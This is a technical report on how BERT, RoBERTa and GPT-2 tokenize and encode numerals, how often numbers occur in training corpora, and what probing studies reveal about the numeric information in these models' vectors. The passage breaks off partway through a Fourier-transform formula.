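# How BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 represent numbers, and what their training text contributes

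## The three models and how a number enters them

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are language models, programs that learn from a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Google released BERT in October 2018. Facebook AI and the University of Washington released RoBERTa, a retrained and improved version of BERT, in July 2019, and OpenAI released GPT-2 the same year. All three learned only by predicting ordinary text, in which numbers appear in dates, prices and distances. They were not trained specifically to do arithmetic or given a number line, yet researchers have found information about the size of numbers inside all three. This report examines what that information consists of, how much of it comes from the frequency and context of numbers in the training text, and how much the design of the model matters.

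In this report, a numeral is a number written in digits, such as 72, and a number word is a number written in words, such as "seventy-two". Magnitude is the size of the quantity that either one represents.

### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes a sentence, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Each vocabulary entry has an index that carries no meaning. In GPT-2's vocabulary, as the blogger nostalgebraist notes in *bpe blues +*, the numeral 4 (with the space before it) is entry 604 and 79 is entry 9225. These indices don't reflect that 79 is about twenty times 4.

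Each model stores an input embedding for every token in its vocabulary. This embedding is a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the small versions. Its values start out random and change during training, after which they are the same wherever the token occurs. The model adds a second vector for the token's position in the sequence and passes the result through a stack of layers, twelve in the small versions. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, mixing in information from other positions. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state.

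The 72 in "72 metres" and the 72 in "72 years old" start with the same input embedding, but their vectors diverge as they pass through the layers. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, measured this divergence for tokens in general, using about 12 million vectors per model. In deeper layers, the differences between occurrences of the same token grew relative to the differences between tokens. A finding about numerals in one layer therefore may not hold in another.

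Researchers mostly compare two vectors using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them: cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Raw cosines can mislead when vectors share a large common component. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (5, 5) to both gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), whose cosine is 0.98. Vectors in the deeper layers of these models share such a component, so a cosine of 0.9 between 71 and 72 means little without the cosine between 71 and an unrelated word in the same layer for comparison.

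### One sentence, two training tasks

Take the sentence "The bridge opened in 1987 and is 72 metres long." With the full stop it comes to eleven tokens.

BERT is a masked model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, selected 15% of the tokens at random as prediction targets, which here means one or two. If 72 is selected, a mask marker replaces it 80% of the time, a random token replaces it 10% of the time, and it stays unchanged the other 10%. The model computes hidden states for the whole sequence, using both "opened in 1987" on the left and "metres long" on the right. It then turns the last hidden state at the target position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. If 72 gets a probability of 0.02, the penalty is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Training then shifts the model's parameters, its adjustable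 numbers, to reduce this penalty.

GPT-2 is an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. It computes the probability of the sentence by multiplying the probability of "The" by that of "bridge" given "The", and so on to the full stop. It predicts 72 from only "The bridge opened in 1987 and is", which could also be followed by "closed" or "now". The hidden state at 72 then helps to predict "metres". Unlike BERT's hidden state for a visible 72, GPT-2's cannot include information from the unit that follows. This affects what researchers can later read from the vectors.

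In both tasks the penalty depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token, so there is no reward for being numerically close. If the correct token is 72 and BERT gives it 2%, the penalty is the same whether the remaining 98% goes to 71 and 73 or to "blue". If the vectors for 71 and 72 end up near each other, the likely reason is that the two numerals occur in similar surroundings, so similar vectors work for predicting both. That is why researchers in this area give the training text so much attention.

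### Sizes and training text

| | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | Masked tokens, plus judging whether two passages belong together | Masked tokens | Next token |
| Small version (12 layers) | 110 million parameters | 125 million | 117 million as printed |
| Larger versions | 340 million | 355 million | Up to 1.5 billion |
| Vocabulary | 30,000 entries | About 50,000 | 50,257 |
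| Training text | BookCorpus and English Wikipedia, 16 GB | The same two plus news, web pages and stories, 160 GB | WebText, 40 GB |

OpenAI says in the notes to its code release, a copy of which is on DagsHub, that the parameter counts in the GPT-2 paper were wrong. Adding up the parameters in the small model's layers gives about 124 million.

BERT was trained on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of Wikipedia, so Wikipedia supplied about three quarters of the text. Devlin and colleagues kept only the running text of each article and dropped lists, tables and headers. Because tables contain many numbers, counting numbers in complete Wikipedia pages does not accurately measure how often they appear in BERT's training text. Training made about forty passes over the corpus, with 15% of tokens as targets in each pass, so a given occurrence of 72 was a target about six times on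 average.

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture and masking task, dropped the task of judging whether two passages belong together, and trained for longer on ten times as much text. The books and Wikipedia text used for BERT make up only a tenth of the total. Most of the rest is news (76 GB) and OpenWebText (38 GB), an open reconstruction of the corpus GPT-2 was trained on.

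That corpus, WebText, came from links that Reddit users had posted and that had earned at least three points from other users. It included no links from after December 2017 and, after cleaning, held slightly over eight million documents. Radford, Wu and colleagues removed every Wikipedia document because many of the datasets they planned to test GPT-2 on also drew on Wikipedia (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Passages that other websites had copied from Wikipedia may have remained. Still, any regularity that the number vectors of BERT and GPT-2 share is unlikely to depend on Wikipedia's articles themselves.

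The small versions of the three models each have twelve layers and 768 dimensions, but they differ in the text, task and length of their training, so a difference in their results cannot be attributed to any one of these.

These models are tiny and old by the standards of 2026. They remain useful for this question because anyone can download them and run them on modest hardware, and above all because their developers described the training text. Testing whether the frequency of 72 shaped the vector for 72 requires counting how often it appears in that text, or in a fair reconstruction of it.

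### How the tokenizers cut numerals

GPT-2 and RoBERTa both build their vocabularies with byte-level byte-pair encoding. This method starts with the 256 possible bytes, which include the digits 0 to 9. It then finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in the text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this about 50,000 times. If 1 and 9 often appear side by side, they are merged into 19. If 19 is then followed by 87 often enough, 1987 also becomes a single token. Whether a numeral gets its own token therefore depends on how frequent it is, and its magnitude matters only so far as it affects that frequency.

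BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, also builds its vocabulary from counts but applies it differently. It finds the longest entry that matches the beginning of a word, cuts there, and repeats the process on the remainder, as Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* explains. Two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. In a vocabulary file in BERT's format that Hugging Face hosts, common entries come first, with 2010 ahead of 100, and 1987 ahead of 64 and 75.

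| Numeral | BERT | GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 1987 | 1987 | 1987 |
| 4500 | Opens with 45 or a longer piece | 4 + 500 |
| 83621 | Opens with 83 or a longer piece, then continuation pieces | Two or three pieces |

The BERT entries for the two larger numerals follow from the longest-match rule. By the count in luisto.fi's *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings*, BERT's vocabulary has all one-digit and two-digit numerals, so the first piece of a longer numeral always has at least two digits. The vocabulary has only 258 of the three-digit numerals and 304 of the four-digit ones, and the great majority of those 304 look like years. For example, BERT splits 799 into 79 and ##9. Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan (2023), in *Estimating Numbers without Regression*, point out that 799 then shares no token with 800, the next integer.

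GPT-2 splits numbers more erratically. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), a post on the blog beren.io, counted 916 single-token numerals among the first 10,000 integers, including everything up to 521 and every year from 1930 to 2020. The other numerals are split in different places even when they are consecutive: 2249 becomes 2 and 249, 2250 becomes 22 and 50, and 2251 becomes 225 and 1. Round numbers are also split inconsistently. In nostalgebraist's listing, 2500 is one token, 3500 is 35 and 00, and 4500 is 4 and 500. According to the course page *tokenizer playground*, one five-digit numeral can take two tokens and the next one three.

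Nostalgebraist's counts differ from those in the beren.io post because GPT-2's tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word that follows it, so a numeral in the middle of a sentence and the same numeral after an opening bracket are different strings. With the space, the first numeral to split into two tokens is 362, and only 45% of three-digit numerals are single tokens. The numeral 485 is one token without the space and two tokens, 48 and 5, with it. Anyone designing an experiment has to watch for this, because two studies of "GPT-2's vector for 485" may be using different tokens.

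A single-token numeral has its own input embedding, which training adjusts each time the numeral appears. A numeral split into several tokens, such as 83621, has no such embedding, so the model has to build any representation of its magnitude in the hidden states, from pieces that also occur in thousands of other numerals. But a single token hides the digits. The model receives 72 as one unit and has to learn from how it is used that it ends in 2.

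Splitting numbers also changes the training task. Devlin and colleagues masked pieces without regard to word boundaries, so BERT sometimes had to restore ##9 when it could see the 79 beside it, a task closer to spelling than to estimating a quantity. For GPT-2, the numbers in "4500 metres" and "4 metres" start with the same token, "4". The probability it gives to that token covers both lengths, and the magnitude is not determined until the next token.

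### Four senses of knowing a number

A claim that a model "knows" the number 72 can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The least demanding property is order, which means that one can tell from the vectors for 72 and 4500 which number is larger. Order does not include distance, so stretching or squeezing parts of the number line would preserve it as long as the numbers stayed in the same sequence.

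Approximate magnitude reflects how far apart numbers are, so 72 is close to 80 and far from 4500. People use it to judge that a tiger weighs hundreds of pounds. Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan test for it by hiding the number in sentences such as "Tigers weigh 600 lbs." and checking whether the model's answer has the right power of ten, as 500 does.

That test would be useless for exact value, which requires distinguishing 71 from 72. Arithmetic needs exact value, but a model can estimate well while constantly confusing neighbouring numbers.

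Parity and last digit don't track magnitude. The numerals 7 and 83621 are both odd, while the adjacent numerals 72 and 73 differ in parity. If a model arranged its numerals along a single smooth line from small to large, the line could encode order and rough magnitude, but parity would be very hard to read from it, since parity flips at every step while the position hardly changes. A model that represents parity well probably has some further structure for it.

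Some numerals in text do not stand for a magnitude. Thawani, Pujara and Ilievski give the 747 in "Boeing 747", postcodes and telephone numbers as examples in *Numeracy enhances the Literacy of Language Models*. The model uses the same token, or sequence of tokens, for 747 the aircraft and 747 the quantity, so training on text about either one changes the same vectors.

### Probes

Researchers find out which of these kinds of knowledge the vectors contain by training a probe, a small model that predicts some property from another model's vectors. The language model's weights don't change while the probe is trained. In the simplest case, the researcher collects a vector h for each of several hundred numerals and fits a linear formula, value ≈ w·h + b, where w is a list of 768 weights and b is a constant.

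A good fit on those same numerals doesn't show that the vectors encode numeric value. The formula has 769 adjustable numbers, so for 500 numerals it can almost always match every value exactly, even if the values are shuffled at random. The researcher therefore fits the probe on some of the numerals and tests it on the rest. If the vectors were arbitrary labels, the weights learned from the other numerals would not help predict the value of a held-out numeral such as 72. When the probe does give a value near 72, the vector for 72 must lie about where the pattern in the other vectors puts it, and that pattern was in the language model before the researcher fitted the probe.

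The strength of this evidence depends on which numerals are held out. Predicting the value of 72 after training on 71 and 73 is much easier than predicting the value of 4500 after training on numerals below 1000. A probe can also use shortcuts. For example, larger numerals tend to split into more tokens, so a probe could make a rough estimate of magnitude from the token count alone. Limiting the test to single-token numerals removes this shortcut.

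The effect of word frequency is harder to remove. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira review two earlier studies that found a correlation between the length of BERT's vectors and word frequency. If smaller numbers are also more common in text, a probe could predict a number's size partly from its frequency, even if the vectors don't encode size itself.

A successful probe also doesn't mean that the model uses what the probe finds. Thawani, Pujara and Ilievski gave BERT the sentence "The … weighs 100 lbs." with the noun hidden, and BERT predicted "statue". It made the same prediction when they changed the weight to 10,000 lbs. The vectors in the two sentences may well have differed in a way that a probe could detect, but the difference did not change BERT's answer.

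## How often each number appears in Wikipedia and web text

A probe can guess a number's size from its frequency only to the extent that the two are correlated in the training text. Several groups have counted the numbers in large corpora, and their results give a rough idea of how strong this correlation is. None of these corpora exactly matches the training text of BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, though Wikipedia and general web pages are close to it.

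*Learning Numeral Embedding* (Jiang, Nian and colleagues, 2020) reports that numerals make up 6.15% of the distinct tokens in English Wikipedia, where a token is a whole word or a whole numeral. They make up only 3.79% of the vocabulary of GloVe, an older method that stores one fixed vector per word and learned partly from Wikipedia. The share is lower because most numerals are rare, and GloVe's limited vocabulary leaves out rare entries. The luisto.fi count implies an even lower share for BERT, with about 660 whole numerals of one to four digits, or roughly 2% of its vocabulary.

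### Years, names and sports statistics

The most direct count comes from van Hage, Ploeger and Hoeksema (2014), in *Number Frequency on the Web*. They counted how often each number occurred in the English Wikipedia of October 2012 and in a late-2012 release of Common Crawl, a public web archive, which contained about 3.8 billion pages. They used a search pattern to find every string that consisted entirely of a number, with or without a sign, a decimal point or a power of ten. They left out number words, which they considered rare.

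The most striking feature in both corpora is a peak just below 2012. It begins after the year 1000 and rises towards the present. The peak is stronger and wider in Wikipedia, which has many historical dates. The other counts in this section have the same peak, at 2004 on the web of December 2004 and in the late 1980s and early 1990s in a British corpus completed in 1994. The peak follows the date of collection, so in WebText, which has no links from after 2017, it is probably in the mid-2010s.

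Round numbers and numbers that serve as names also appear in both corpora more often than their size would predict. Examples are 737 (the Boeing), 90210 (the Beverly Hills postcode) and 360 (degrees in a circle). Van Hage and colleagues found more model numbers such as 501 in Wikipedia, and more prices, postcodes and telephone numbers in Common Crawl. Wikipedia has so many pages of sports statistics that they dominate some regions of the distribution. One such statistic is a baseball pitcher's earned run average, which is usually a decimal such as 3.75.

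The sports numbers probably affect BERT less than they affect this count, because Wikipedia mostly presents such statistics in tables, which BERT's training text doesn't include. Years would have stayed in the text because they occur throughout ordinary sentences.

Van Hage and colleagues found almost no correlation between magnitude and frequency across all numbers. Decimals distort that result because numbers with one decimal place, two decimal places and so on each form a separate descending series. For integers alone, the correlation was about −0.25 in both corpora after a transformation to straighten the curve. On that transformed scale, magnitude accounts for about 6% of the variation in frequency.

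The correlation between frequency and magnitude is weak largely because of the long tail of rare, mostly large numbers. Van Hage and colleagues found a closer link among the most frequent numbers. The numerals that have their own token in BERT or GPT-2 are frequent, so a probe could probably learn a good deal about the size of those below 1000 from frequency. Between 1000 and 2000, frequency would mislead the probe, since 1987 is far more common than most three-digit numerals.

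### Round numbers

Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira (2006) showed in *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web* that round numbers need separate treatment. In December 2004 they looked up the integers from 1 to 100,000 in Google and recorded how many pages contained each. Of about 8 billion indexed pages, 4.7 billion contained 1, 3.0 billion contained 2004 and 154 million contained 1000. These figures are a search engine's estimates. They also count each page once, however many times the number appears on it, so they understate how much more often the smallest numbers appear than larger ones.

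No single curve fitted the frequencies of all the integers. The frequencies of powers of ten fell slowly as the numbers got larger, while those of non-round numbers (any number that doesn't end in 0) fell much faster. Non-round numbers of similar size had similar frequencies, with a typical spread of about 10%, but 777 appeared 1.65 times as often as its neighbours, and 666 appeared 1.25 times as often.

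*Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of roundness. Woodin and colleagues extracted 1.7 million numbers from the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words of British speech and writing from the late twentieth century. Unlike van Hage and colleagues, they included number words, so "three" and 3 count as the same number. These are their counts for three powers of ten and the integers just above them:

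| Round number | Occurrences | Next integer | Occurrences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14,819 | 101 | 429 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 6,975 | 1,001 | 54 | 129 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,778 | 1,000,001 | 9 | 531 |

The advantage of round numbers grows with magnitude. Rounding explains this better than visual beauty does, because a writer can describe a crowd of 103 as 100 but not a crowd of 100 as 103, and people round large quantities more coarsely than small ones. Van Hage and colleagues attribute the excess of round numbers to their visual beauty, which makes them attractive as names, as in the Fiat 500, but that can't be the main reason for the pattern in the table. Woodin and colleagues discuss rounding along with several other explanations, and say that frequency data alone are not enough to choose between them.

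They also found that some kinds of roundness raise a number's frequency more than others. They used a scheme from earlier work in which a number has "10-ness" if it is a power of ten multiplied by a whole number from 1 to 9, as 300 and 7,000 are. It has "5-ness" if it is 5, 50, 500 and so on multiplied by one of those whole numbers, and "2-ness" and "2.5-ness" work the same way. A regression on all integers from 1 to a million estimated how much each property raised frequency at a given magnitude. 10-ness had the largest effect, followed by 2.5-ness and 5-ness. Multiples of ten with none of these properties, such as 810, got a smaller boost, and being a multiple of five had almost no effect.

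The ranking is more useful than the size of the estimates. The number 100 has all of these properties, and multiplying their estimated effects would make it about 20 million times as frequent as 101, but it is actually 35 times as frequent. About 90% of the integers in the regression have six digits, so the estimates mostly describe numbers far larger than those with their own token in a language model.

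### Small numbers and different kinds of text

In the British National Corpus, the number 1 accounts for 18.1% of all integers, 2 for 10.8% and 3 for 5.9%. This is partly because people encounter small groups more often than large ones and can count them more easily. People also choose units that keep numbers small, such as 10 minutes instead of 600 seconds. Zero is an exception, ranking 57th in frequency.

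These counts need correcting for a language model, because "three" and 3 are different tokens. In the written part of the corpus, two thirds of the numbers from 1 to 9 are number words, while 93% of those from 10 to 999,999 are numerals. The numeral 3 therefore accounts for only a fraction of the occurrences of the number three, and counts of numerals alone will start lower and fall less steeply than counts that include words. These proportions also cast doubt on van Hage and colleagues' assumption that number words are rare enough to ignore, at least for single digits in edited English.

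In the British corpus, numbers are also three times as frequent in informative writing as in fiction, at 2.1 per 100 words compared with 0.7. The numbers in informative writing are larger and more varied, with 1 to 9 making up only 44% of them, compared with 78% in fiction. About three quarters of BERT's training text was Wikipedia, and the rest was books. If Wikipedia resembled the corpus's informative writing and the books resembled its fiction, about 90% of the numbers in BERT's training text came from Wikipedia. This rough estimate suggests that the books did little to change the overall distribution of numbers from Wikipedia's.

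### Benford's law

Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in a collection of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

By this formula, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. If all nine digits were equally likely, each would begin 11.1% of them. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) traces the law to the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who noticed in 1881 that the first pages of logarithm books were the most worn. The physicist Frank Benford confirmed the pattern in more than twenty data sets in 1938. *Benford's Law Applies To Online Social Networks* (2015) mentions that his data included numbers from ordinary prose in *Reader's Digest*.

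The law follows if the count of each number N is proportional to 1/N. The total count for numbers from 100 to 199 is then roughly proportional to ln 2, and the total for numbers from 100 to 999 is roughly proportional to ln 10. Numbers that begin with 1 therefore make up ln 2 / ln 10, or about 30.1%, of all occurrences of three-digit numbers. The share is the same for numbers with four or more digits.

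Van Hage and colleagues tested the law on both corpora with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value was 0.87 for Common Crawl and 0.075 for Wikipedia. Since neither is below 0.05, they concluded that both corpora follow the law. They considered Wikipedia's result borderline and attributed this to the many years mentioned in its text, which begin with 1 or 2.

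These p-values are weak evidence. A high p-value means only that the test found no significant departure from the law, and it depends heavily on sample size. A test on every numeral in 3.8 billion pages would detect even a trivial departure, so a value of 0.87 suggests that the test used far fewer numerals. Shao and colleagues provide better evidence. They compared the law directly with the digits in the 22.4-terabyte training corpus of OLMo 2, a recent open language model, and found a close match.

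Even a perfect match with Benford's law would show little about how often individual numerals appear, because the law groups numbers by their first digit. It counts 1, 15 and 1987 together, so a corpus could match it and still contain a large surplus of years, or more instances of 100 than of 101.

### Two exponents that are easy to confuse

To compare corpora, researchers often summarise how fast counts fall with magnitude in a single number, the frequency exponent α:

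count(N) ∝ N^(−α).

With α = 1, a number ten times as large is a tenth as frequent. With a smaller α, counts fall more slowly.

Van Hage and colleagues report exponents, also written α, of 1.88 for Common Crawl and 2.20 for Wikipedia. These appear to describe how many different numerals share a given frequency, which is a different quantity from the α above.

The difference is visible in a made-up corpus where each number N from 1 to 1,000 occurs 1,000/N times, so that α is 1. The number 10 occurs 100 times and 100 occurs 10 times, so ten numbers occur at least 100 times and a hundred occur at least 10 times. In general, 1,000/k numbers occur at least k times, which means that how many occur about k times falls roughly as 1/k². The exponent of this decline, usually called γ, is 2, even though α is 1.

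| | α | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often does the number N occur? | How many different numbers occur k times? |
| Falls with | Magnitude, N | Frequency, k |
| Value in the made-up corpus | 1 | 2 |
| Web pages in 2004 (Dorogovtsev and colleagues) | 0.5 for powers of ten, 1.3 for non-round numbers | – |
| Common Crawl (van Hage and colleagues) | – | 1.88 |
| Wikipedia (van Hage and colleagues) | – | 2.20 |

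There are two good reasons to place van Hage's figures in the right-hand column. The first is that they use the definition in Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, which gives an exponent of 2.20 for the words of *Moby Dick*. That exponent describes how the number of words with a given frequency falls as that frequency rises, and words have no magnitude. The second is van Hage's own first-digit result. If counts fell with magnitude at an exponent of 1.88 or 2.20, more than half of all numbers would begin with 1, and the corpora would clearly break Benford's law.

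Van Hage and colleagues connect Wikipedia's higher exponent γ with "relatively many highly frequent numbers", which fits this reading less well because a higher γ implies relatively few. They may have been thinking of the peak of years, but their two-page paper doesn't explain the fitting method.

Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019), in *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law*, connect the two exponents with the formula γ = 1 + 1/α, where α describes how frequency falls with rank. The formula holds exactly only for very high frequencies. It converts van Hage's figures of 1.88 for Common Crawl and 2.20 for Wikipedia to α values of 1.14 and 0.83. These values indicate that counts fall faster with rank in Common Crawl. Mistaking van Hage's original figures for values of α would lead to the wrong conclusion that counts fall faster in Wikipedia.

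Even the converted figures aren't values of α as defined here, because they are based on ranking numbers by frequency rather than by size. The two rankings would match only if every number were rarer than all smaller numbers, which isn't true of years and round numbers. Van Hage's counts also include decimals and negative numbers.

The exponents also don't establish that number frequencies follow a power law, the name for any relation of the form above. An exponent measures how steep a line is, not how well it fits the data. Van Hage and colleagues nevertheless argue that the frequencies follow a power law because the exponents are close to 2, and that Common Crawl follows it more closely because its exponent, 1.88, is closer to 2. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) applied a proper test of fit to 24 data sets and firmly ruled out a power law for seven of them.

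### How much more often does 10 occur than 100?

If counts follow a power law, the ratio between two of them depends only on α:

count(10) / count(100) = (100/10)^α = 10^α.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found α = 0.77 for integers up to 1,000 in OpenWebText. At that value, the number 10 occurs 5.9 times as often as 100 and about 35 times as often as 1,000. If α were 1, those ratios would be 10 and 100.

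The numbers 10 and 100 are both powers of ten, and a single exponent for all integers poorly describes how often they appear. With the exponent of 0.5 that Dorogovtsev and colleagues measured for powers of ten, 10 would appear on only 3.2 times as many pages as 100. With their exponent of 1.3 for non-round numbers, a tenfold increase in size makes a number 20 times rarer. Similarly, in the British National Corpus, 100 is only 2.1 times as frequent as 1,000, while 101 is 7.9 times as frequent as 1,001. The regression by Woodin and colleagues, which separates the effect of roundness from that of magnitude, gives an even steeper fall, equivalent to an exponent of about 1.6.

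A study that uses the exponent α to predict how a model should represent numbers has to state which numbers it covers, because the α for a mixture of round and non-round numbers depends on the proportion of each. That α also does not show the extra occurrences of multiples of ten, which form a periodic pattern in the counts.

### Numerals with several uses

All these studies count how often a numeral occurs without identifying what it stands for. Woodin and colleagues distinguish three uses. A cardinal number gives a quantity, as in "six apples", an ordinal number gives a place in a sequence, and a nominal number serves as a name, as in a bus route or telephone number. Because they wanted to study quantities, they removed explicit ordinals such as "6th", along with some telephone numbers and clock times. They could not check every remaining number in context, nor could anyone else working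 at this scale.

Some numbers occur much more often than their size and roundness predict. The ten with the largest surpluses are all between 1984 and 1993 and mostly appear as years. Among non-round numbers outside the range from 1,000 to 2,000, the largest surpluses belong to 80486, a microprocessor, then 2001, a year and part of the name of a savings plan, and 999, the British emergency number. Numbers such as 38,211 rank high because the corpus includes political and economic records that repeatedly cite the same pages of a news archive.

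The relation between a number and magnitude depends on how the number is used. A price is an amount, but 500 may be a lot or a little depending on the currency and the goods. A score of 3 is high in football and very low in basketball. The years 1987 and 1988 are close in time, and texts about them are probably similar, but 1988 isn't a larger amount of anything. For identifiers, even closeness means nothing, since bus routes 72 and 73 may be nowhere near each other.

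The counts also refer to whole numbers, while a model learns from tokens. GPT-2 splits "4500" into the tokens 4 and 500, so each "4500" in its training text adds one occurrence of each token. The token 1987 occurs mostly in dates, so for "1987 metres" the model starts from an input embedding learned mainly from sentences about a year.

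## Probing studies: reading a number's value from its vector

Numerals have many uses in ordinary text, so a model trained on that text might not encode their values. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether BERT and several older kinds of word vector encode these values. It did not test RoBERTa or GPT-2.

NAQANet, a program that answers questions about short passages, scored 89 out of 100 on questions about which of two things is larger, but only 49 on the whole test. No part of its design represented magnitude, so Wallace and colleagues reasoned that the information came from its word vectors. They trained probes to look for it there.

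### Three tasks

In the list-maximum task, the probe receives the vectors for five numbers and must pick the largest, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. In the decoding task it must output a number's value from its vector, and in the addition task it must output the sum of two numbers from their vectors. The list-maximum probe was an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The other two probes were small three-layer networks, and Wallace and colleagues also tried a linear formula for decoding.

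For each of five random shuffles of the integers in a range, such as 0 to 999, the researchers trained the probe on 80% of the integers and tested it on the other 20%, so a held-out numeral such as 72 nearly always had 71 or 73 in the training set. The five-number lists were hard because the numbers in each lay close together. In the range up to 9,999, most were within about 20 of a common starting point, so a list might include 4,496, 4,503 and 4,511.

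The table gives the share of correct answers on list maximum and the typical (root-mean-square) error on decoding. Word2vec, like GloVe, stores one fixed vector per whole word. ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, builds its vectors from characters. The last row shows an untrained character-based network with random weights.

| Vectors | List maximum, 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9,999 | Decoding error, 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9,999 |
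|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16% | 23% | 21% | 29.9 | 293 | 2,883 |
| word2vec | 90% | 78% | 71% | 2.3 | 18.8 | 333 |
| GloVe | 90% | 78% | 72% | 2.2 | 13.8 | 174 |
| ELMo | 98% | 88% | 76% | 2.4 | 13.5 | 62 |
| BERT | 95% | 62% | 52% | 3.2 | 29.0 | 432 |
| Untrained character network | 97% | 87% | 84% | 2.6 | 9.7 | 44 |

BERT does well with numbers up to 99, but beyond that it does worst of the four pre-trained models. The results for addition are similar. In the range up to 999, the typical error was 68 with BERT's vectors and 17 with GloVe's.

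The 52% understates how much information about numbers BERT's vectors held. A probe that always predicted the average of the range would have a decoding error of about 2,887, almost exactly what random vectors gave. BERT's error of 432 is 15% of that, so the probe accounted for about 98% of the variance in the numbers' values. BERT's vectors evidently held approximate magnitude, but not precisely enough for the probe to tell 4,503 from 4,511 reliably.

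### Does the tokenizer explain BERT's score?

Wallace and colleagues suspected that BERT's tokenizer lowered its scores, since it can split two numbers of similar value, such as 799 and 800, into very different pieces. The scores are consistent with this. On the list maximum task, they drop most sharply between the first and second ranges, and BERT starts to split numerals above 99.

But the scores of GloVe and word2vec, which had a single vector for every numeral in the test, also fell by almost 20 points from the smallest range to the largest. Splitting numerals can therefore explain at most the part of BERT's decline beyond that. Another possible cause is that the probes used bare numbers as input, while BERT had learned from running text. Wallace and colleagues warn that language models may behave strangely on such input. They did not train BERT with a different tokenizer, which would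 have separated these causes.

GPT-2 can retain information about a numeral even when it splits the numeral into several tokens. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used numbers up to 999,999, which GPT-2 splits into two or three tokens, and could read the last three digits almost perfectly from the hidden state at the final token. They took that state from a middle layer, after several layers that could combine information from the separate tokens.

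### Failure outside the training range

The scores above are all for numbers within the probe's training range. Wallace and colleagues also trained a decoding probe on integers from −500 to 500 and tested it on numbers outside that range, as far as −2,000 and 2,000. It failed with every kind of vector. With BERT's vectors, the predictions mostly stayed near the highest value in the training set, while with word2vec's they fell as the true number rose.

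Accuracy at finding the maximum of a list also fell on numbers outside the training range. After training on numbers from 0 to 150, the BERT probe scored 35% on numbers from 151 to 160 and 14% on numbers from 151 to 200, which is below chance. The ELMo probe scored 65% and 38% on the same ranges.

This shows that the probes had not learned a general rule for turning a vector into a value. It is weaker evidence about BERT, because neural networks often fail outside their training range whatever their input. A character-based network that Wallace and colleagues trained together with the probe did much better on list maximum, with 73% accuracy on numbers up to 200, but it also failed to extrapolate in the decoding task.

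### Word vectors without a trained probe

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, examined vectors from GloVe, FastText and Skip-gram (a form of word2vec) by comparing cosine similarities for 2,260 numbers, without fitting a probe. They did not test BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2.

In the easiest test, the vector for 3 had to be closer to the vector for 4 than to that for the most distant number, such as 1,000,000. The vectors passed between 82% and 96% of the time. When the comparison was with the second-nearest number, so that 3 had to be closer to 4 than to 5, the best score was 63%, with 50% expected by chance. The hardest test required 4 to be the closest of all the numbers to 3, and the best vectors passed it 18% of the time. Most vectors also did no better than chance at placing 3 closer to "three" than to "four".

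Like BERT's vectors in the probing study, these vectors encoded rough magnitude but did not clearly distinguish neighbouring numbers. Naik and colleagues looked for the cause in the training text by finding which words most often followed numbers from 1 to 10, and which followed large numbers, in a million sentences each from Wikipedia and a news corpus. Small numbers came before "million", "percent" and the names of months. Numbers above 500 came before "census", "election" and "world", and numbers above 3,000 or 10,000 came before address and postcode words such as "block" and "ZIP". A model that learns from neighbouring words can use these differences to separate 3 from 10,000, but 3 and 4 appear next to nearly the same words.

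They also retrained the vectors on two samples of 56 million sentences, one made up entirely of sentences with numbers and the other drawn at random. The number-rich sample gave no significant improvement, which suggests that the vectors were limited by how little the contexts of neighbouring numbers differ. The vectors had only 100 dimensions and were trained with a window of five words, so a model that processes whole passages could still capture finer differences.

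### Probes of the wrong shape

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) argues that the probes were at fault for what had been the usual conclusion for several years, that language models represent numbers imprecisely. A linear probe assumes that the value rises steadily along some direction. If the numbers run from 0 to 999, the probe's output for 72 has to land between 71.5 and 72.5 to be exactly right, so it can be off by only 0.05% of the range. If the model stores part of the value as waves that repeat every few numbers, a linear probe for the value can make little use of them.

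The discrete Fourier transform detects such waves. Suppose e(n) is the input embedding of the number n, for n from 0 to N − 1. In the notation of Fu and colleagues, the transform at frequency ν is

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn),

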